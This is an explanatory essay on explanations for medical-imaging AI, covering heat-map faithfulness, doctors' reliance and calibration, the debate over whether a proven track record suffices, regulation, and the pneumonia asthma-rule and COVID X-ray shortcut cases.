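# Why explanations of machine diagnoses matter to doctors: confidence, finding errors and training novices

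## What an explanation of a machine diagnosis is and what it is meant to do

A machine-learning system for medical imaging produces a diagnosis from an image, usually with a number beside it. For a patient's chest X-ray, a doctor might see the output "pneumonia, 87%" and a patch of colour over the lower right lung, red in the middle and fading to blue at the edge. The patch is a *heat map*, an overlay marking the regions of the image that some method scores as most important to the output. It is meant to help the doctor decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

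*Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2023) reproduces an example from CheXpert, a neural network for chest X-rays, in which a heat map accompanies the line "Pulmonary edema, p = 0.824" (pulmonary edema is fluid in the lungs).

Early medical programs such as MYCIN did not need an overlay to explain a diagnosis, because they followed rules that people had written down, and a doctor could ask which rules had led to the answer. A neural network has no such list of rules. *CheXplain* (2020), a study of how physicians make sense of CheXpert's output, reports that developers built CheXpert from 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients. Whatever the network learned from those images is stored in numerical weights that no doctor can read.

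An *explanation*, in the broad sense, is any information that appears with a model's diagnosis and should tell the doctor why the model gave it. Doctors could use it for three things: to justify their confidence in a sound diagnosis, to catch an unsound one, and to teach a trainee what to look for in the next image. (Whether they need it at all from a system with a proven record is a separate dispute.)

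### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no added explanation because a person can read them. For example, a doctor can add up a risk score that gives two points for fever and three for low blood oxygen, and see which item decided the result.

When nobody can follow how a network reaches its output, developers usually run a second procedure on the finished model to explain it. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) describe the main procedures to practising radiologists in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Heat maps are the most common. Grad-CAM computes them from the gradients in the network's last convolutional layer, while LIME covers up pieces of the image and records how the output changes. Two methods can mark different parts of the same X-ray, such as a mass in the lung and the edge of the picture. Durak and colleagues warn against then choosing the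 map that fits one's own hunch.

*Example-based explanations* show the patient's image beside similar past cases with known diagnoses. A counterfactual version shows an altered image that would change the output, such as the same mammogram with a smaller and smoother lump.

Other methods use clinical terms. For example, a radiologist may want to know whether a lung-nodule model responds to spiculation, the spiky edge that often goes with cancer. A technique called TCAV takes one set of images with spiky nodules and another with smooth ones, and finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates the two sets. It then computes the share of cases in which moving in that direction raises the cancer score. Finally, language models can write a *chain-of-thought explanation*, a step-by-step rationale produced together with the diagnosis.

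These all differ somewhat from the explanations radiologists give each other. Kaufman and Kirsh watched seven radiologists and six residents explain 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners. The explainer would point to a region, name the finding there ("ground glass opacity"), sometimes say which visible feature justified the name, and then suggest a likely cause and a next step, hedging and mentioning alternatives along the way. A heat map only points to a region, so the doctor has to work out alone what is under the red patch and why it would indicate pneumonia.

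### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the doctor also sees a hazy area in the lower right lung, where the patch is, the heat map looks convincing, or *plausible*. It is *faithful* only if the pixels under the patch drove the output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

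An explanation can have either property without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a flawed classifier that uses information in the background of the image to separate sick from healthy patients. An explanation that highlights the background would look absurd to a doctor, but it would be accurate about the classifier and very useful, because it would reveal the flaw.

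The opposite case, in which a heat map overlaps a lesion even though the model used other evidence, is more troublesome. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that the structure of the image or the way software prepared it can cause this overlap. Durak and colleagues recount an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively scrambled a network's learned parameters and found that several popular methods still produced similar heat maps. Those maps followed edges and textures in the image and had little to do with what the network had learned. Written rationales have the same weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined how many of the medical concepts cited by language models had driven the answer. The share was 19.2% for symptoms and only 31.8% for anatomical terms, the best of the reported categories.

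A doctor can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but judging whether it is faithful to the model requires changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Nobody does this during a clinic, so a doctor can't tell an unfaithful heat map that highlights the lesion from a faithful one. A heat map that highlights an unexpected area at least gives the doctor a reason to stop, though the fault may be in the map rather than the model.

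### Explaining the model or justifying the diagnosis

A doctor who asks why a system diagnosed pneumonia may want evidence for the diagnosis rather than an account of how the network reached it. CheXplain surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who order an X-ray and act on the report, and then designed a prototype with physicians' help. This work led to a distinction between *explanation*, in a narrow sense, and *justification*. An explanation covers how the system got from the pixels to its output. A justification is evidence from outside the image that the diagnosis is right, such as the patient's earlier X-rays, another kind of scan, or how common the disease is. Radiologists tended to want details of what the system had marked in the image, while referring physicians often wanted justification. The questions about AI were speculative because few such tools were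 in clinical use at the time.

Users can easily mistake a justification for an explanation. CheXpert takes a single X-ray as its input, but the prototype showed the patient's earlier images next to the current one. Four physicians and two medical students tried it, and two of the physicians thought the AI had analysed the earlier images as well.

Some models reach their output by comparing the new image with stored prototypes from past cases, and those prototypes explain the diagnosis. If a separate search finds similar past cases afterwards, they may support the diagnosis, but they show little about how the model reached it.

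### What would count as success

*Warranted confidence* is high when the diagnosis is likely to be right and low when it is not. It is measured by *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A doctor who says she is 90% sure on each of fifty X-rays and is right about 45 of them is well calibrated. If heat maps raise her confidence to 98% and she is still right about 45, her calibration has worsened. Researchers who asked her only whether she trusted the system more would count the heat maps as a success.

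The system's own 87% needs the same check. It is calibrated if about 87 of every 100 X-rays with that score turn out to show pneumonia. Durak and colleagues caution that a model can give a wrong diagnosis a high probability. Doctors also find such figures hard to use. A radiologist who helped to design CheXplain asked, "Why AI is only 90% sure, why is it not 100% sure?" The designers responded by lining up X-rays with low, middling and high scores for the same finding, so that the physician could see what an 80% case looks like.

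An explanation helps doctors find errors if they override wrong advice more often with it than without it, and do not also reject more correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The best-known failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may rely on a system they do not much trust. Their review found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them used novices with no special knowledge of the task, so most of this evidence is a poor guide to how doctors behave.

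Referring physicians in the CheXplain survey expected to want an explanation mainly when they thought the AI was wrong or could not tell whether they or the AI was right. This is another obstacle to catching errors, because a doctor who makes the same mistake as the machine has neither reason to look at the explanation.

An explanation meant to train novices should make them better at reading images without the system. A fair test compares trainees who practised with explanations to trainees who practised on the same images without them, and measures how well each group reads new images unaided. Better scores while the heat map is on the screen are weak evidence of learning, because the trainee may be copying it. One medical student liked CheXplain because "it tells you what areas to look at if you are not sure", which is help with the case at hand. The study did not test how well the student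 could read images afterwards without it.

### How accuracy can rise through deference alone

Testing for errors caught takes some care with the arithmetic, because a doctor can become more accurate just by obeying more. Take an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who rejects right advice gets the case wrong. A doctor who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer, and let us say that this works 60% of the time. If she follows a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice, then her number of correct diagnoses is

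80 × *r* + 20 × (1 − *w*) × 0.6.

At first she follows 80% of all advice, whether it is right or wrong. She gets 64 diagnoses right by following the advice and 2.4 by overriding it, for a total of 66.4. If an explanation merely makes the system more persuasive, so that she follows 95% of all advice, she gets 76 + 0.6 = 76.6 right. Her accuracy rises by ten points, but she now rejects one of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of four.

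An explanation might instead help the doctor tell right advice from wrong, so that she follows 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. She then diagnoses 72 + 7.2 = 79.2 cases correctly. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for an AI that is right in only 50 cases.

| How the doctor uses the advice | Correct diagnoses, AI right in 80 of 100 | Correct diagnoses, AI right in 50 of 100 |
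|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of all advice | 66.4 | 46 |
| Follows 95% of all advice | 76.6 | 49 |
| Follows 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 79.2 | 63 |
| Follows all advice | 80 | 50 |

With the better AI, the discerning doctor and the obedient one differ by only 2.6 cases in 100, which a small study would probably miss. With the worse AI, they differ by 14. The discerning doctor also does slightly worse than the better AI would do alone, because she rejects eight of its correct diagnoses and corrects only 7.2 of its wrong ones. With the worse AI, she rejects five correct diagnoses and corrects 18 wrong ones.

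Following more of the AI's advice, right and wrong alike, raises the doctor's accuracy whenever the AI's share of right answers is more than 0.6 times its share of wrong ones. On these assumptions, that includes any AI that is right more than 37.5% of the time. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) analyse the yes-or-no case, where rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so the break-even point is 50%. They conclude that an explanation can improve accuracy solely by making people follow more recommendations.

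The overall rate at which people follow an AI's advice is no better as a summary. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject. A study therefore has to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

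In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the results are split by whether the advice was right, people with explanations followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, against 69.9% without) but overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%), though the latter difference could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

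*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered written questions, then could revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited in support (a justification, in CheXplain's terms). The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they took its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it.

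These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the passages experimentally. A physician who already doubted the answer may have been quicker to call the passages unsupportive. Still, reporting only the rise in accuracy would have left out the 15 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer for a wrong one that seemed to be supported by a source.

### What doctors say they want

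In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, whom they describe as physicians although 15% were medical students. Of the respondents, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. The respondents also rated eight forms of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

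Heat maps averaged 2.73 for understandability, below the 3.24 for no explanation, and participants thought they slowed diagnosis. A plain box around the suspicious area scored 3.67. The box with a written report scored highest, at 4.18, and also came first for completeness, speed and usefulness in practice.

The participants then judged one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each form of explanation. Across all the forms, half of them trusted the false diagnoses. Some of the explanations contained grounds for doubt. In one published sample, a reader could compare the diagnosis of atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) with the report underneath, which describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and otherwise clear lungs. Heat maps were associated with the most false diagnoses, but each form of explanation had only one wrong case, so the cause could have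 been a misleading heat map or a difficult X-ray. Half of the diagnoses the doctors saw were wrong, so the survey can't show how they behave with a good system. The results do suggest that doctors can like a format that doesn't keep them from making errors. With the box and the report together, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

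## Whether a proven track record is enough

Most of the doctors in Wagner and Schlippe's survey wanted an AI to explain its diagnoses, but they may not need explanations. Suppose a system has read 10,000 chest X-rays from one hospital's patients, and follow-up confirmed 95% of its diagnoses. A doctor at that hospital has a good reason to believe the system's next diagnosis. Some philosophers and lawyers think this reason is enough, and that regulators should ask developers for test results rather than explanations.

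### The comparison with drugs

The argument that a proven track record is enough often starts with drugs. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and the reason lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in using both because experience and trials had shown that the drugs worked. A diagnostic model can pass trials too, and a doctor may then rely on it without knowing how it works. If she insisted on a less accurate model because she could follow it, more of her patients would be misdiagnosed.

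Medical history gives this argument a good deal of support, because it shows that a convincing account of why a treatment should work is much weaker evidence than a test of whether it does. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back, and it took clinical trials to show they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and more died than in the control group, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

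The step about accuracy is weaker. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) oppose a legal requirement for explanations, but they accept that complex models perform not much better than simple ones when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements per patient. They expect a real loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences. Even there, computing a heat map after the model has produced its result does not change the model or its accuracy. Accuracy would fall only if regulators refused to approve any model that an explanation could not closely approximate, since developers would then have to give up some of the most complex ones.

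### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, generalize the argument. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. The staff are justified in trusting a particular dose, without seeing inside the program, because the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of its reliability comes from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that the results are not an artefact of how developers built the model, looking at the history of successful and failed implementations, and asking experts.

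Durán and Jongsma call this view *computational reliabilism*. Under its formal definition, a system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if it is unreliable and its earlier good results were luck. This comparison sets no minimum, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether 85% accuracy is good enough for chemotherapy.

They also argue that explanations can't supply the trust doctors are looking for. Suppose an algorithm classifies skin cancers, and a second procedure relates its outputs to the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor sees an appealing picture and believes it shows how the algorithm works. But the second procedure may be just as opaque as the algorithm and may leave out variables that mattered. She would need a reason to trust it too, and a third procedure to explain the second would raise the same problem.

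However, if a track record is enough for a doctor to trust an opaque diagnosis, it would also be enough for her to trust an opaque explanation. A heat-map method that repeatedly passes tests of faithfulness has such a record. So the regress shows that explanations need testing, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

Few explanations have been formally tested. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a count of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one formally measured their quality. The review also cites a mammography study in which three heat-map methods placed their hottest point inside the lesion in 41%, 30% and 35% of cases. It is unclear from those figures whether the maps misrepresented the model or the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but either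 would be a problem for a doctor who takes the hot spot to be the lesion.

Near the end of their argument, Durán and Jongsma add transparency to the signs of reliability, and even call it necessary. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability can justify trust without transparency.

### False reassurance about single cases

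Babic and colleagues worry more about how explanations affect the people who read them. Many explanations come from a second, simpler algorithm that developers fit to the black box's outputs, not to the patients' actual diagnoses. It can't match the black box perfectly, or the two would be the same. A doctor who takes the simpler algorithm's explanation for the real reason gets what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". She feels she understands the diagnosis better, and becomes more confident in it, without having learned how the black box reached it.

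These explanations can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, even if the image looks the same to a radiologist. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the failures of current methods.

The description of a second algorithm fits LIME, which builds a simple model around a single prediction, better than it fits a gradient method such as Grad-CAM. An approximation can still be informative. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 collection of arguments and rebuttals, includes the reply that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. This seems right, but physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, and a heat map rarely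 comes with guidance on when it is unreliable.

Whether explanations make doctors overconfident depends on how doctors behave, so analysing the algorithms cannot settle it. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations might make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Babic and colleagues instead want well-designed clinical trials, at least for the riskier devices, that measure how a system performs in the hands of its intended users. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts keep examining it. But Babic and colleagues also report that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusted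 such a device as she trusts an approved drug would usually be wrong to assume that it had been tested in the same way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with several dozen signatories, likewise proposes that experts verify and certify a system's performance rather than try to explain it afterwards.

Babic and colleagues would also let users change the inputs and see how the output responds. This alternative to explanations still provides some explanation. If a diagnosis disappears when a doctor removes one laboratory value, she learns something about why the model gave it.

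### When the hospital changes

A pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, but the input to an imaging model varies with the scanner, its settings, the software that prepares the image and which patients doctors send for a scan. Mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images have learned features of the machine and done worse on other machines, and chest X-ray models have failed in new hospitals for similar reasons. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

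So a model's track record is for its use on particular equipment with a particular kind of patient. The drug analogy still holds, up to a point. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, and a hospital could accept a model in the same way and test it again after buying a new scanner. But doctors know not only that lithium works but also when it is dangerous, such as for people with severe kidney disease. The equivalent for a model would be a list of the images it tends to misread, which an overall accuracy of 95% does not provide.

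A model's track record can also become outdated. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin's mechanism stays constant while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Developers can prevent this by freezing the model, but that would not help in Véliz and colleagues' other example, in which a model judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is doubtful, the model is rightly more likely to judge the cancer serious if the patient lives in a postal district with a toxic factory. Five years after the factory closes, the extra risk has gone, but the model still makes the same adjustment, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have done any harm.

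A yearly audit of the model might not catch this. Once a surgeon has removed a harmless tumour, nobody can observe that it would have stayed harmless, so the audit may count the case as a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment. An explanation that listed the postal district as a reason for the diagnosis could also help, if it was faithful and the doctor knew about the factory.

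### Whether this patient is one of the errors

Even at the hospital where it was measured, an accuracy of 90% doesn't show the doctor which ten patients in a hundred have the wrong diagnosis. A confidence score, like an explanation, differs from patient to patient, and if it is well calibrated it may be all she needs. The limits of an overall accuracy figure therefore may not settle the case for explanations, though advocates often treat them as decisive.

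Suppose the system gives 20 of 100 patients a score of 70% and the other 80 a score of 95%, and that both scores are accurate. It is wrong about six patients in the low group and four in the high group. The doctor can closely check only the 20 low-scoring cases and still have a chance to catch six of the ten errors, without needing an explanation.

An explanation would have to help her find the four errors in the high group. Suppose the heat map lies outside the lungs in eight of those 80 cases, and that three of the four errors are among those eight.

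| Cases | Number | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Score 95%, map on the lungs | 72 | 71 | 1 | 98.6% |
| Score 95%, map outside the lungs | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |

Here the map separates cases that the score had lumped together. If the system had been right in 95% of the cases with an odd map as well, the map would have told her nothing about errors, however interesting it looked. In general, with *s* for the score and *e* for the explanation, the explanation carries extra information about errors only if

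P(AI right | *s*, *e*) ≠ P(AI right | *s*).

Another argument against showing doctors explanations is that developers can use them to adjust the score instead. If errors are more common when the map highlights areas outside the lungs, developers can program the system to lower its score in those cases. The doctor would then see 62.5% instead of 95% and would not need the map. Developers can do the same with any pattern they can measure in the explanations.

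Only the doctor has some of the relevant information, so the developer can't include it in the score. She may know that the factory has closed, or that the dark line under the red patch is a tube a colleague inserted an hour ago. An explanation, unlike a bare score, lets her combine this knowledge with what the model used. This argument for explanations is narrower than the usual one, but I think it is harder to rebut.

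Real confidence scores are also less accurate than the ones in this example. Developers can improve on the model's raw probability with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the same image through the network many times with different parts switched off, or *deep ensembles*, which compare several separately trained networks. If the answers vary a lot, the system flags the case for a human. But if chest drains went with pneumothorax in the training images, every network in an ensemble may learn to rely on the drain. They will then all diagnose pneumothorax in a patient whose pneumothorax has healed but whose drain is still in place, and the system will report little uncertainty. A faithful heat map would reveal that the networks were relying on the drain.

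In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept uncertainty estimates as another sign of reliability, but not as sufficient on their own. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (2025) proposes that developers build explanations and uncertainty estimates together, so that a system also shows why it is unsure. A doctor could act on that reason, for example by repeating a blurred scan.

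### Answering for the decision

Doctors have to answer for the diagnoses they act on, which seems unfair when they can't examine how a diagnosis was reached. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them could fully explain. The comparison is not quite fair, because a radiologist draws the conclusion from an MRI image, whereas a diagnostic model supplies the conclusion itself.

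An explanation matters more when the doctor cannot check the conclusion some other way. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and disagree about the pneumonia without knowing anything about the network. It is much harder to dispute a warning that a premature baby with no symptoms yet will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the warning came with its main reasons, a nurse might notice that one of them was a temperature reading from a faulty sensor. Durán and Jongsma say doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. A doctor given only a score could hardly judge whether the sepsis warning was reasonable.

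Durán and Jongsma also use the sepsis warning to argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a warning and still have to work out how to respond. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. An account of the network's reasoning would not settle what the doctor should do.

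Patients also deserve reasons. Véliz and colleagues describe a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy, where neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma would have such a system rank several treatments and give the risks of each, so that the patient can choose. That would solve much of the problem, and developers could solve more of it by stating plainly what they built the system to maximise. Neither step explains the individual output. For a diagnosis, the doctor can often give the patient reasons from outside the model, such as the fever, the cough and the haze on the X-ray.

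Babic and colleagues make an exception where fairness is at stake. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would prefer a model that people can read from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. An after-the-fact approximation would not be enough, because patients who are denied a machine are entitled to know the actual rule.

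### What the law asks for

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The reasoning is that a doctor who can see the basis will catch the mistakes. A trial has since tested this assumption with hospital clinicians and a deliberately biased model.

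*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the exemption does not cover software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. Such software, including systems that read X-rays, therefore stays under FDA oversight however well it explains its results. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding joint principles on transparency, which call for information about a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, how the model works.

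The European Union's AI Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Providers must make these devices transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions covering performance, limitations and human oversight. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but according to the same review, this right does not apply to medical devices. The review also does not interpret the EU's data-protection law as creating a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision.

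The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices. On this account, neither the US nor the EU requires the maker of an X-ray system to show a doctor why the system gave a patient a particular diagnosis.

### What an explanation would have to add

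Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested a closely related question by giving 257 medical students 15 real cases each. The students estimated the probability of the possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model that was right 73.4% of the time, and then revised their estimates. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis and others saw probabilities. Only some students in each group received an explanation.

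Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Since the advice was usually right, the students gained overall. The paper puts the net gain at 3.2 points, but its own figures imply

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9.

The 3.2 figure leaves out the loss from wrong advice. Students who were unsure beforehand gained 13.8 points when explained advice was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong. Showing probabilities did not solve the problem, because explanations made the probabilities too persuasive as well.

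This looks like the kind of deference that can raise accuracy without improving judgement. But the participants were students, and a language model's probabilities are not the same as a calibrated score, so the experiment doesn't show whether an experienced doctor given a well-calibrated score would gain anything from an explanation.

*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people who see explanations with people who don't, while keeping the AI's predictions the same. To test an explanation against a track record, researchers would also have to tell every doctor how accurate the system had been on similar patients and show every doctor the same calibrated score. If the doctors who also saw the explanation then relied on the system more appropriately, the explanation would have helped them beyond what the record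 and score did.

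## Two models that were right for the wrong reasons

Developers and specialists can study explanations to check what a model has learned before it reaches any doctor. Two of the best-known errors in medical machine learning were found this way, one in models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and the other in networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Both kinds of model had done well on test data.

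### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they had an *AUC* of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

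The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

This was a true pattern in the data, though it looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that fewer of them died. Using the prediction as the project intended would have been dangerous, because a hospital that followed the rule would treat asthma patients as outpatients and take away the care that had kept them alive.

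Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients among them had also gone to intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk would have scored better than one that didn't.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they held the networks back because they couldn't see what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive care, and the networks might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but it stored this in a single weight, which they could change from negative to positive.

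The readable rule revealed a problem in the data. The researchers inferred that the networks had the same problem, but nobody found the error in the networks themselves.

### A model that a doctor can edit

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a *generalized additive model*, which people can read but which is more flexible than logistic regression. The dataset had 46 variables for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. If *p* is a patient's probability of dying, the model is

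log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one variable, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ shows how a pair of variables, such as age and cancer, does so together. Doctors can view the curves as graphs and the pairs as coloured grids. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

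The program fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor would have 56 terms to read. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about the same work, reports that the model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy here, which fits what Babic and colleagues concede about data with a few meaningful measurements per patient.

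To work out a patient's risk, a doctor reads one number off each graph and adds them up. Take a man of 86 with a temperature above 41.5°C. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. His age adds 0.35 and his fever adds about 1, so if his other values make no difference, the total is −0.85 and his risk is

1 / (1 + *e*^0.85) ≈ 30%.

Now suppose he also has asthma and the model subtracts 0.3 for it (an invented figure, unlike the others). His risk falls to 24%. A doctor reading the list of terms can see that the asthma term has the wrong sign. She can set it to zero, which brings his risk back to 30%, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. If it added 0.3, his risk would be 37%.

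Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the model's predictions overall. Choosing the right positive number for the asthma term is harder. Hospitals seldom left asthma patients without intensive care, so doctors can't get the number from the data and have to estimate it from what they know about the disease. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model might make things worse, because the new model could attribute some of the benefit of intensive care to another variable, such as wheezing, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

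When Caruana and colleagues read all the terms, they also found problems that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

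Other features of the curves remain ambiguous. The risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because people's activity and health insurance change when they retire, or because of some other variable correlated with age. The curve shows exactly how the model uses age, but not why patients of different ages fare differently.

The method also becomes harder to use as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built another model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can check that many, so the researchers displayed the six that contributed most to each patient's risk. For an X-ray, the variables would be single pixels, and a curve showing how the risk changes with one pixel's brightness would mean nothing to a doctor.

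### X-ray networks that learned the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) doubted these results because of where the training images came from. A typical dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific figures and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, would let a network tell the positive cases from the negative ones. Such a feature is a *shortcut*, which predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to the disease.

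Research groups had mostly published instructions for building their networks rather than the networks themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore built hundreds of versions. They tested the networks on new images from the same sources, and then on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the original ones.

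DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost 47% of their advantage over guessing in the first direction and 60% in the second.

The gap might instead have come from differences in how the cases were chosen. X-rays in scientific publications probably show obvious cases of COVID-19, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish cases as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

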